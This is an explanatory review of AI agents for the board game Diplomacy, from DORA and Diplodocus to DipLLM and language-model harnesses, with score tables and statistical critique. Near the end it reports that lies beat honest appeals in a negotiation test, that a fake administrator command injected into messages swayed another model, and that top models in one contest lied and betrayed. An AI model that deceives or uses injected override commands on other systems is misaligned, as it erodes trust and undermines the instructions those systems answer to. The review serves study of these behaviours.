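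Playing against six identical opponents may have made it harder still. Anthony and colleagues warn that agents can be hard to exploit without being good at the game, for example if they all play prearranged moves and unite against anyone who departs from them. SearchBot has no such arrangement, and it also did well on webDiplomacy as the only program among six people. But six SearchBots run the same search with the same estimates, so each can probably predict the others' moves better than a person's, an advantage the expert did not have.

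## New opponents, 2021 to 2022: the ranking measured again

DipNet, Blueprint, BRBot and SearchBot all learned from human games. Three of SearchBot's four authors, Anton Bakhtin, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown, then worked with David Wu on DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. DORA did very well in games with copies of itself but poorly in games with unfamiliar agents. The group's next two agents, piKL and Diplodocus, used human games again, in a new way. Tests of the new agents also included some of the 2020 agents, and the results only partly matched the 2020 ranking.

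### How DORA learned the game

DORA stands for "Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration". Bakhtin and colleagues gave it two neural networks, one to propose actions and one to estimate each player's final score. Both start out knowing nothing about how people play. On every turn of a training game, the program goes through these steps:

1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 actions for each player.
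2. Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among them, using the value network's estimates.
3. The double-oracle method looks for better actions to add to the list.
4. Each player usually draws an action from the equilibrium. About one time in ten, the player picks a candidate at random, so that the program keeps exploring.
5. The proposal network learns to predict the equilibrium, and the value network learns the score that the equilibrium leads to.

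Leaving out some details, the update to the value of a position s is:

new V(s) = (1 − α) × V(s) + α × [sum over all combinations of actions a of σ(a) × V(position after a)]

Here σ(a) is the probability of the combination a in the equilibrium, and α controls how fast the program learns. The program first learns to value positions one turn away from a win, then positions two turns away, and so on. With seven players there are too many combinations to add up, so the program estimates the sum from samples.

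SearchBot runs a similar search, but only while playing. Its value estimates come from human games, whereas DORA's come from games in which every player searches.

The researchers first tried the method on a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against five of the best players of this version on webDiplomacy, including the top-ranked one, and averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Despite these results against top players, a program trained to exploit DORA beat it in about 90% of games.

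### Strong in the majority, weak in the minority

The seven-player results were very different. The table gives sum-of-squares scores from Bakhtin and colleagues' 2021 paper; an equal share is again 14.3%. DNVI-NPU is a variant of DORA that started from networks trained on human games.

| One copy of… | vs six DipNets | vs six SearchBots | vs six DORAs | vs six DNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% ± 0.4 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.1% ± 0.0 |
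| SearchBot | 49.4% ± 2.6 | – | 1.1% ± 0.4 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |
| DORA | 22.8% ± 2.2 | 11.0% ± 1.5 | – | 2.2% ± 0.4 |
| DNVI-NPU | 45.6% ± 2.6 | 36.3% ± 2.4 | 3.2% ± 0.7 | – |

DORA looks far stronger than SearchBot only when one SearchBot plays six DORAs and scores almost nothing. One DORA playing six SearchBots averages 11.0%, slightly less than a seventh SearchBot would. DORA beats groups of DipNets, but by much less than SearchBot does.

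The researchers then trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random start. One copy of the first averaged 7.5% against six of the second, and one copy of the second averaged 3.2% against six of the first. If the two differed only in strength, at least one of them should have earned an equal share (about 14.3%) or more, but both fell well short. Each training run had apparently settled on its own way of playing, which worked among copies of the same agent but not among copies of the other.

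Support orders show how this can happen. Suppose France and Germany both want to drive England out of Belgium. France can move in with German support, or Germany can move in with French support. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, since a player who changes orders alone ruins the attack. But if France comes from a group in which Germany always moves and Germany comes from a group in which France always moves, both will give support and neither will attack. A game of Diplomacy contains many choices like this.

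Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that seven-player Diplomacy probably has several incompatible equilibria. They didn't measure how close DORA was to an equilibrium of the whole game, so the scores directly show only that the playing styles are incompatible. That incompatibility alone makes self-play unreliable preparation for games with people, because a program can't learn human conventions by playing copies of itself.

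Human games can supply that information. DNVI-NPU was trained like DORA, but its networks first learned to imitate human players, and the original imitation network always suggested the candidate moves in its training games. It averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots. A SearchBot retrained with the same newer network design averaged only 13.9%, so the design doesn't explain DNVI-NPU's result.

More self-play then made DNVI-NPU worse against agents that had learned from people:

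| Training updates | DNVI-NPU vs six DipNets | DNVI-NPU vs six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

When the researchers also let the suggestions change during training, the agent scored only 20.5% against six SearchBots after 100,000 updates. They got their best agent by holding the suggestions fixed and stopping training early, but this gives no control over how far the agent drifts before training stops.

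### piKL: a price for unusual play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a more direct way to limit the drift. Their method, piKL, searches for an equilibrium on each turn as SearchBot does, but subtracts a penalty from a player's score for playing differently from people:

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected score with policy π, given what the others do. The *anchor policy* τ comes from imitation learning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name, which measures how far π is from τ:

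D(π, τ) = sum over all actions a of π(a) × log[π(a) / τ(a)]

λ determines the size of the penalty for diverging from human play. Always playing an action that people choose 1% of the time gives a divergence of log(100), or about 4.6, so the penalty is 4.6 × λ. With λ at 0.1, this is 46 percentage points of expected score, more than almost any single action could gain. With λ at 0.001, it is less than half a percentage point.

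If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability in proportion to:

τ(a) × exp(expected score of a / λ)

In the Burgundy example, BRBot (2020) expected to score 0.18 without support and 0.17 with it. Suppose that people support the move 70% of the time, which is close to Blueprint's estimate for the opening turn. The penalty then changes France's policy as follows:

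| λ | Cost of always playing a 1% action | France moves without support |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | Infinite | 30% |
| 0.1 | 46 points | 32% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 points | 54% |
| 0.001 | 0.46 points | Over 99.9% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 100% |

With a large λ, France plays like a human and gives up most of the gain from searching. With a small λ, it drops human habits for even a slight advantage, but still follows them when two actions are about equally good. Following them could matter a great deal when one of two allies has to attack and the other has to support.

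The search applies the penalty to all seven players. Like BRBot (2020), it predicts that opponents will mostly follow human habits, but it also predicts that they will avoid actions that would hurt their position too much.

piKL replaces regret matching with *hedge*, a related procedure that gives every action some probability, even one with negative regret. An action's probability grows exponentially with its regret.

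### Prediction and strength at different penalties

Jacob and colleagues tested their agents on 226 no-press games kept out of training. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation network. With λ at 0.001, it was less accurate but still about 6% better than search without a penalty. DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of orders and DNVI-NPU 37.8%, further evidence that self-play had led them away from human play.

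The researchers also played each version against their imitation network, in both directions. HedgeBot searches using hedge and RMBot using regret matching, both without a penalty.

| Agent | One copy vs six imitators | One imitator vs six copies |
|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% ± 1.4 | 8.3% ± 0.9 |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% ± 1.7 | 2.5% ± 0.4 |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% ± 1.7 | 1.8% ± 0.3 |
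| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% ± 1.7 | 2.1% ± 0.3 |
| piKL, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% ± 1.7 | 1.6% ± 0.2 |
| HedgeBot | 46.5% ± 1.7 | 1.5% ± 0.2 |
| RMBot | 46.2% ± 1.7 | 1.4% ± 0.2 |

With a penalty of 0.1, piKL was clearly stronger than imitation and predicted people just as well. A smaller penalty of 0.001 scored about six points (2.6 standard errors) higher than no penalty, because the penalty improves the search's predictions of the other six players. The test favours piKL here, since its opponents played exactly the policy it used as its anchor, and people would be harder to predict.

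### The five older agents in one pool

Jacob and colleagues also tested the older agents in mixed company, which Gray and colleagues had not done. They put DipNet, DipNet RL, Blueprint, BRBot (2020) and SearchBot in a pool with three of their own agents, and drew the seven players for each game at random. They ran six versions of the pool, changing one agent each time. Here are two of them:

| Agent | Pool with piKL (λ = 0.001) | Pool with HedgeBot |
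|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| DipNet RL | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Blueprint | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| BRBot (2020) | 16.1% | 14.7% |
| SearchBot | 13.4% | 14.1% |
| New imitation network | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| RMBot | 31.3% | 32.2% |
| piKL | 32.9% | – |
| HedgeBot | – | 31.7% |

The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.7 points. In the first pool, BRBot (2020) is 2.7 points ahead of SearchBot, about three and a half standard errors, although SearchBot had won both of their direct matches. BRBot also leads in the other five pools, if one figure is a misprint. (The paper gives SearchBot 36.1% in one pool, but the eight averages should add up to about 114%, and they do so only if the figure is 16.1%.)

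The reversal makes sense because half the agents in the pool play without search, and BRBot had always done better than SearchBot against such opponents. Which of the two ranks higher depends on who else is playing.

DipNet RL, the version trained further through self-play, finished ahead of DipNet in all six pools, by between 0.3 and 1.1 points. Paquette and colleagues' TrueSkill ratings had put DipNet RL slightly behind. It now seems likely to be a little better against a mix of opponents, but the difference is tiny compared with the benefit of adding search.

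### Diplodocus: a range of penalties

Some people play mostly by habit and others calculate carefully, but using a single λ models them all the same way. Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper therefore replaced the fixed penalty with a range of values. In each round of the search, the program draws each player's λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so the predicted opponents are a mixture of habitual and calculating players.

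The agent, Diplodocus, plays the policy for λ = 0.0001, which barely penalizes unusual actions. It therefore chooses actions almost entirely by their expected value, while the players in its search remain unsure what type it is. On the first turn, it uses higher penalties and plays at λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

Diplodocus trained in much the same way as DORA, but its networks started from human games, the penalized search replaced regret matching, and there was no double-oracle step. The human anchor stayed the same throughout training, so the penalty kept pulling the agent back towards human play. Of the two versions trained, Diplodocus-Low used penalties of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1. Diplodocus-High's score rose greatly during training, and its network still predicted human orders well. The networks of DORA and of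 DNVI, a version of DNVI-NPU whose suggestions could change, did not keep predicting human orders well.

Using the range of penalties only during play, with networks trained purely on human games, improved little or not at all on plain hedge. Using it in training as well helped greatly, so much of the benefit seems to come from better value estimates. Value estimates learned from human games reflect how often people blunder, so they can be wrong for positions that are safe only with accurate defence.

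For comparison, the researchers also trained BRBot (2022). In each of its training games, one player had no penalty and the other six imitated people. BRBot (2022) thus learned a best response for the whole game, while BRBot (2020) computes one only for the current turn.

### The population test

Bakhtin and colleagues tested each agent against a fixed population of eight others. They added the agent to the population, filled all seven seats at random, and counted only games that included the tested agent. An agent could fill more than one seat, but about two-thirds of the counted games would have exactly one copy of the tested agent. Each test used 1,000 games.

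The eight agents in the population were:

- one that plays a best response to an imitation policy on each turn;
- two that use regret matching on top of human-imitation networks;
- four that use Diplodocus's search on top of human-imitation networks;
- one that trained by self-play with a high penalty.

The results, each with a standard error of one percentage point, were:

| Agent | Score against the population |
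|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | 20% |
| BRBot (2022) | 18% |
| DNVI | 15% |
| HedgeBot | 14% |
| DORA | 13% |
| FPPI-2 | 9% |
| SearchBot | 7% |
| DeepMind's imitation network | 6% |

The first seven agents share one network design, and the researchers retrained the older ones. The last three are the original published versions. Diplodocus's lead over the rest of the first seven is therefore good evidence that its training and search work better. The population suits Diplodocus, since five of the eight agents use the same kind of search, but BRBot (2022) and DNVI-NPU also learned from human games and still finished at least eight points behind.

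SearchBot finished near the bottom, two points behind FPPI-2, DeepMind's self-play agent. That difference is only 1.4 standard errors, so the two are about level. Every agent in this population uses search, and most have better networks than SearchBot's.

### Why HedgeBot scored twice as much as SearchBot

HedgeBot follows SearchBot's overall design but uses different networks and a different equilibrium procedure, so their scores alone don't show which difference is responsible for the gap.

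Jacob and colleagues' pools help to separate the effect of the networks from that of the procedure. RMBot and HedgeBot used the same networks but different procedures, and scored 32.2% and 31.7% in the same pool, a difference well within the margin of error. SearchBot used regret matching, as RMBot did, but with older networks, and scored only 14.1%. The change from regret matching to hedge therefore explains little or none of the gap between SearchBot and HedgeBot.

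For the "newer networks", Jacob and colleagues replaced the graph convolutions with a transformer, and shuffled the names of the seven powers during training so that the network could apply what it learned as France to Turkey. They also trained a new value function on positions that they had first played forward by four to eight phases. This function predicts the result of such a continuation, whereas SearchBot has to play one out every time it evaluates a position. The transformer alone was probably not the main cause, since it hardly helped SearchBot in the DORA experiments. The search settings also differed, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single change.

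HedgeBot uses the same basic idea as SearchBot and earned an equal share among strong agents, so the gap isn't evidence that the idea was poor. SearchBot earned its 7% in a population with no people and no agents that play by imitation alone, so we can't conclude from that score that it would do worse than an average person.

### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then tested Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, BRBot (2022) and DORA against people. SearchBot did not play. Each agent played 50 games, always as the only program against six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts and came from webDiplomacy and Diplomacy mailing lists. They knew every game included a program, but not which power it played. The researchers paid them by the hour so that nobody would profit from colluding.

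To keep games to a few hours, the tournament gave players five minutes per turn and ended games at random. The chance of ending was 20% at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, and 40% a year after that. About 41% of games that nobody had won should therefore have continued past the start of 1912. Everyone knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them. The contractor running the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

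The table shows the top eight of the 43 participants with at least five games, as well as DORA. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength and the powers each player drew.

| Rank | Player | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
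| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot (2022) | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| 7 | Human | 102 | 18% ± 8 | 8 |
| 8 | Human | 96 | 17% ± 3 | 51 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus were clearly better than an average participant, but the order at the top is much less certain. Diplodocus-High finished four points ahead of BRBot (2022), and the standard error of that difference is nearly six points. The researchers say the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. The main evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot is the population test, where the gap was ten or eleven points.

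BRBot's 23% is a good result for a fairly simple idea. A best response to imitated human play evidently works well against people, at least when the agent has trained for the whole game and its opponents have little time to learn how it plays.

DORA scored 13%, close to an equal share, which is respectable for a program that had never seen a human game. Its score was 14 points, or 2.8 standard errors, below Diplodocus-High's. This gap is the tournament's clearest evidence that human data helps an agent play with people.

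### Why 27% and 26.6% can't be compared

SearchBot had averaged 26.6% on webDiplomacy in 2020, almost the same as Diplodocus-High's 27%. It would be wrong to conclude that two years of work had achieved nothing, because the two figures come from very different games:

| | SearchBot, 2020 | Diplodocus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Whoever joined the games on webDiplomacy | Recruited players, from beginners to experts |
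| Did they know about the program? | No | Yes, but not which power it was |
| Time per turn | Usually 24 hours | Five minutes |
| End of the game | A win or an agreed draw | A win, a draw or a random stop |
| Scoring of draws | Usually equal shares | Sum-of-squares |

Scoring alone can shift the result by several points. When Gray and colleagues rescored SearchBot's games by sum-of-squares, its average rose above Diplodocus's. Other differences remain after rescoring. A random stop around 1910 can turn a game that a strong player was about to win into a draw worth perhaps 40%. The participants in 2022 may also have been better or worse players than those SearchBot met. A fair comparison would have required SearchBot to play in the same tournament.

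### Three experts, three opinions

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three Diplomacy experts to review the agents' tournament games. Each expert received 28 games, seven from each agent, without knowing which agent was which.

| | Strongest agent | Most like a human | Best partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Expert 2 | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High |
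| Expert 3 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts preferred a version of Diplodocus, but the first called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and the second called it "very weak". They had reviewed different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. The first expert also ranked BRBot (2022) just ahead of Diplodocus-High.

The experts' comments on cooperation fit how each agent had been trained. DORA sometimes offered sensible supports but misjudged what people would do, and as France it attacked Italy, its only ally. BRBot signalled friendship to every neighbour at once, which the first expert considered the same as signalling nothing. BRBot had no particular reason to be consistent, since it trained against an imitation policy whose moves depended little on how BRBot had treated it. Diplodocus-High could form alliances, but the third expert noticed that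 it kept proposing the same one after the other player had refused.

The second expert mainly complained that Diplodocus-Low abandoned its own territory for risky adventures. As Germany, it held Edinburgh while its home was under attack. A similar habit impressed others. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus often gave up areas that people would consider vital and pushed into places that were easier to defend. A professional player quoted there says that people learn to avoid this approach as they gain experience, but that Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of the no-press game. He has since used some of its ideas, with some hesitation.

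## Language models as players since 2022

The agents of 2019 to 2022 used networks trained only on Diplomacy. Language models, which are trained on huge amounts of general text, have since played the game, but usually with messages allowed or against opponents that the earlier agents never played. One language-model agent, DipLLM, has a no-press score against six DipNets, so it can be roughly compared with the agents of 2020.

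Meta's CICERO, presented in November 2022, combined a language model for writing messages with a move planner developed from the no-press agents. All four SearchBot researchers worked on it, as did Andrew Goff, the champion who had reviewed SearchBot's games. The planner predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation, using a network trained on human games. It then searches for better actions with a version of piKL, the search method that penalizes unusual play. The chosen actions guide CICERO's messages. In 40 full-press games against people online, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This full-press result isn't comparable with the no-press averages of SearchBot and Diplodocus, even though Wongkamjan and colleagues later attributed CICERO's success mainly to its moves.

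### DipLLM chooses one order at a time

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open general-purpose language model with about eight billion weights, to play no-press Diplomacy. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task.

DipLLM uses a language model to choose orders one unit at a time. Each prompt describes the board in words and lists last turn's orders, the orders already chosen this turn and some candidate orders for the next unit. In one example, Turkey has ordered its army in Bulgaria and its fleet in the Aegean Sea to support a move from the Ionian Sea to Greece. The model then picks one of six candidate orders for the fleet in the Ionian Sea, and any choice except the move to Greece wastes both supports. DipNet's LSTM also coordinated units by choosing each order based on the ones already chosen that turn.

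Xu and colleagues tested how much this method and the fine-tuning each contributed, in games against six DipNets:

| Version of the model | Score | Won | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders at once, not fine-tuned | 0.2% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| All orders at once, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| One order at a time, not fine-tuned | 9.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| One order at a time, fine-tuned (DipLLM) | 29.4% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

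Surprisingly, the small language model in the third row, which had no Diplomacy training, won about as often against six DipNets as Albert had (5.8%). The model chose from a shortlist of candidate orders, which may explain much of this result. In the Turkish example, the list leaves out legal orders such as holding or moving to Albania. If most of the listed orders are sensible, even a careless choice does limited damage.

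### Learning from a search

DipLLM's training data came from two earlier systems. DipNet played games to supply positions, and piKL searched each position for 256 rounds, using DipNet as its model of human play. DipLLM learned to make the same choices as the search without running it, much as SearchBot-clone had learned to imitate SearchBot.

The policy that Xu and colleagues wanted the model to learn gives each complete action a a probability in proportion to this weight:

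w(a) = exp[Q(a) + β × log τ(a)]

Q(a) is the action's expected score in the search, τ(a) is its probability under DipNet, and β, set to 0.1, controls how much human habits count. piKL also divides the sum in brackets by its penalty. Leaving out this division changes how concentrated the policy is but not how it ranks the actions.

The search rates complete actions, but the model needs a target for each separate order. Xu and colleagues define an order's value as the logarithm of the total weight of all the complete actions that contain it and the orders already chosen. Suppose France has only two armies and three possible actions, with invented weights:

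| Army in Paris | Army in Marseille | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to Burgundy | Supports Paris | 5 |
| Moves to Burgundy | Moves to Spain | 3 |
| Moves to Picardy | Moves to Spain | 2 |

The actions that send Paris to Burgundy have 8 of the 10 units of weight, so the model should choose that order 80% of the time. If it does, Marseille should support the move with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. Multiplying the two gives 50%, which is the supported attack's share of the total weight. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds in every case, so in principle the model can choose orders one at a time without changing the probability of any action.

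Adding up the weights of every possible continuation would take too long, so DipLLM uses the weight of a single complete action from the search, which would count Paris to Burgundy as 5 instead of 8. This is a good approximation if one continuation far outweighs the others, but not if several have similar weights. The proof applies to the full sum, so it doesn't guarantee that DipLLM learns the intended policy.

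Xu and colleagues call that policy an equilibrium policy. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games, players who keep updating their policies in this way end up, on average, within a certain distance of an equilibrium:

largest possible gain from switching = β × log(1/τ), for the action that people are least likely to choose

If people choose that action 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.46. This is a very loose guarantee when a whole game is worth 1, and it doesn't extend to seven players. The paper reports no test of DipLLM's exploitability, so its distance from an equilibrium is unknown.

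Xu and colleagues checked that fine-tuning moved the model towards the search's choices on the opening turn. Their example is an army in Munich, which they assign to England, although Munich is German. The search mostly moves it to Silesia or the Ruhr, and fine-tuning made the model much more likely to do the same. The move to the Ruhr is a favourite of human players, but SearchBot's search almost never chose it. DipLLM's target seems to stay closer to human habits, which makes sense with β at 0.1, because Jacob and colleagues had found that piKL predicts people about as well as pure imitation does at that setting.

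### What "1.5% of the data" means

According to Xu and colleagues, DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as CICERO. They estimated the amount of CICERO's data from its use of graphics processors, up to 448 at a time, because its developers had not published the number of games.

The comparison also leaves out most of the earlier training that DipLLM relied on. DipNet was trained on more than 150,000 human games, the search used a value function learned through reinforcement learning, and Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. DipLLM needed little training of its own because it built on this work.

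The paper's comparison of DipLLM with DipNet after both had trained on the same new games is a better test of efficiency. DipNet began ahead, but DipLLM overtook it with 100 games of data and led by 6.7 points with 500. A few hundred games is very little by the standards of earlier agents, so DipLLM evidently learned quickly.

The two programs used different training methods, however, and the method affects the score. Xu and colleagues' language model scored 29.3% with their own training method and 23.4% with PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse choices, it scored 1.2%. The researchers attribute the low DPO score to the difficulty of judging which of two actions is better when the result depends on six other players and many later turns.

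### How convincingly did DipLLM beat CICERO?

All of DipLLM's games were no-press, so CICERO had to play without the messages it was built to use. In the main comparison, no agent searched during play. Each game had one copy of one agent and six of another, and these are the lone agents' averages over a range of opponents:

| Agent | Score | Won | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% ± 0.1 | 22.3% ± 0.2 | 27.4% ± 0.1 |
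| CICERO | 20.8% ± 0.3 | 20.5% ± 0.2 | 29.4% ± 0.2 |
| DNVI | 6.6% ± 0.1 | 4.3% ± 0.1 | 59.9% ± 0.7 |
| DORA | 5.7% ± 0.1 | 4.7% ± 0.1 | 62.3% ± 0.8 |
| DipNet | 1.8% ± 0.1 | 1.1% ± 0.1 | 68.8% ± 0.7 |

DipLLM and CICERO are far ahead of the rest, but the difference between them is small. It looks decisive only because the reported standard errors are so low, and they are hard to believe. A win rate of 22.3% with a standard error of 0.2 points would require roughly 40,000 independent games, and the figures for OpenAI's o3-mini would require about 30,000. The paper doesn't give the number of games. The ± figures probably measure something else, such as variation between batches of games. With 1,000 games per agent, DipLLM's lead in games won would be about one standard error.

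In another test, DipLLM played without search against six copies of CICERO that searched on every turn. Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM won more than one game in seven, however many rounds of search CICERO used. DipLLM also took 10% to 20% as long as CICERO to choose its orders.

A further experiment casts some doubt on the size of this advantage. The researchers added search to DipLLM, and its score rose from 16.7% without search to 18.1% with five rounds and 20.2% with ten. They name DipNet as the opponent in one place and CICERO in another. CICERO seems more likely, since DipLLM without search had scored 29.4% against DipNets. If so, DipLLM without search scored only 2.4 percentage points above an equal share against six CICEROs and won 13.1% of the games, slightly less than one in seven.

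Xu and colleagues illustrate how DipLLM wins with a game in which it played England against CICERO as France. England's armies in Burgundy and Picardy kept the French busy while its fleets attacked the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic Ocean. England captured Spain the following year and eventually took all of France. The researchers call this deception, but DipLLM had no separate mechanism for misleading anyone, and an attack on a weak point looks like a feint afterwards if the enemy's units were somewhere else.

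### DipLLM and the agents of 2020

Neither SearchBot nor Diplodocus was among DipLLM's opponents. The closest thing to a common scale is each agent's score when it plays alone against six DipNets:

| One copy of… | Score against six DipNets | Searches during play? |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 20.2% | No |
| DipLLM | 29.4% | No |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | Yes |
| BRBot (2020) | 67.3% | Yes |

The scoring rules differ slightly. Gray and colleagues gave a sole winner the full 100%, while Xu and colleagues describe a score that applies the sum-of-squares formula even after a win. A winner with 18 centres, facing two rivals with eight each, would then score 324/452, or 71.7%. Their results fit this reading, because in one test DipLLM won 69.7% of its games but had an average score of only 60.7%, which would be impossible if every win scored 100%.

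Counting wins in full might add four to seven percentage points to DipLLM's 29.4%. DipLLM would still be far behind SearchBot and BRBot, but further ahead of Blueprint. Blueprint is the fairer comparison because neither it nor DipLLM uses search. These comparisons are still approximate. Xu and colleagues credit DipNet to Paquette and colleagues in some places and to Anthony and colleagues in others, so their DipNet may not be the one that Gray and colleagues used.

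The results for DipLLM and Diplodocus can't be linked in a similar way. DORA and DNVI played in both Bakhtin and colleagues' population test and Xu and colleagues' comparison, but the other opponents and the method of filling seats differed. DipLLM's lead over DORA therefore doesn't show whether it would beat Diplodocus. CICERO was also an odd choice as the agent to beat, since Diplodocus was the one built for no-press play.

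Results against DumbBot may also allow a comparison with the older agents. A project in the winter of 2025–26 reportedly trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model from Alibaba, for no-press play and won 80% of its games against DumbBot. DipNet had won 74.8% when it played alone against six DumbBots. The two figures are comparable only if Qwen3-14B also faced six of them. Even then, a small difference in win rate against such a weak program would reveal little about how the two agents would do against SearchBot.

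### General-purpose models without special training

Xu and colleagues also tested DipLLM in no-press games with three models that had no special training for Diplomacy. DipLLM averaged 60.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%. At least one of the detailed figures must be wrong, because DipLLM reportedly won 69.7% of games but finished with the most centres in only 68.2%, and a winner always has the most centres. DipLLM's lead is still so large that it was very probably the best of the four.

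In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a test harness, a program that lets almost any language model play full-press Diplomacy. It describes the board in text and lists every legal order, along with the enemies and unclaimed centres closest to each of the model's units. The models exchange messages before they write their orders. If a model gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again, and if the order is still invalid after further attempts, the unit holds.

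In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion weights. The games ran until 1925 at the latest. Duffy and colleagues use their own score:

game score = last year alive + centres + years left when the model won (if it did)

With years counted from 1900, a model eliminated in 1908 scores 8. A model that survives to 1925 scores 26 with one centre and 35 with ten. A model that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Survival counts for much more in this system than in sum-of-squares scoring, where a player with ten centres would score a hundred times as much as a player with one.

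Larger models generally did better, and o3 and Kimi-K2 scored highest. The scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The confidence intervals overlap, though, and the models always played France, one of the easiest powers, against the same opponent. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't show which current model is best.

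Duffy and colleagues ran the same test without messages for o3 and Kimi-K2. In full-press, o3 led by only 0.65 points, well within the range of chance. In no-press, it led by 3.1 points, a gap that would arise by luck about 2% of the time if the models were equally good. The researchers had noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours, and suggest that this made it less likely to take their territory.

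This idea is plausible but weakly supported. The reported probabilities imply a standard error of about 1.3 points for the no-press gap and 2.4 for the full-press gap. The two gaps therefore differ by less than one standard error, and messages may have made no difference.

### Prompts can matter as much as the model

Duffy and colleagues found that small models often wasted turns. With the original prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote the prompt three times, each time urging the model to attack more, and the figure fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the original prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one.

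Ten games is a small sample, but this change is larger than most of the differences between models. A low score with a plain prompt may therefore reflect a poor grasp of what the game rewards rather than an inability to work out good moves.

Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders in the main test were invalid, even though the harness lists the legal ones. DipNet and its successors can't issue invalid orders because they mask them out. Such errors may account for part of the gap between general-purpose models and specialized agents.

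### Tests of talk as well as moves

CICERO's online games and Duffy and colleagues' main test measure negotiation and moves together, so a high score could come from either. Duffy and colleagues also tested negotiation separately, using a position in 1920 in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of messages to improve these relations, using a method the researchers assigned. Mistral-Small controlled the other six powers, and the researchers repeated the test 20 times for each method.

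Lies and sincere apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator command telling the other model to obey Turkey worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, but improved relations more than twice as much. People wouldn't fall for that command, so success at persuading Mistral-Small is poor evidence of skill at persuading people. The experiment recorded only how the models described their relations with Turkey, not whether they then ordered different moves.

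Other contests between language models also allow messages. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the most successful models in its games lied to and betrayed the others. In the league behind Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, every player is the same model, Claude, with a different prompt, except for two simple scripted programs. Its ratings therefore compare people's skill at writing prompts. The league scores games that reach the turn limit by each player's share of the centres, without squaring.

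CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists 15 language models and no specialized Diplomacy agents. Scores range from 31% for AFM-4.5B to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. They have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the 14.3% benchmark doesn't apply to them.

Good Start Labs, where Duffy works, has also trained a much larger version of Qwen3, with 235 billion weights. According to the lab's *Diplomacy RL*, the model learned by reinforcement learning to play France against six copies of Grok-4-fast, without first imitating human games. Training against one fixed opponent resembles BRBot's method (2022), except that Grok-4-fast doesn't imitate people. A best response to Grok-4-fast may exploit habits that people don't have, and a model that has only played France may struggle to defend Austria.
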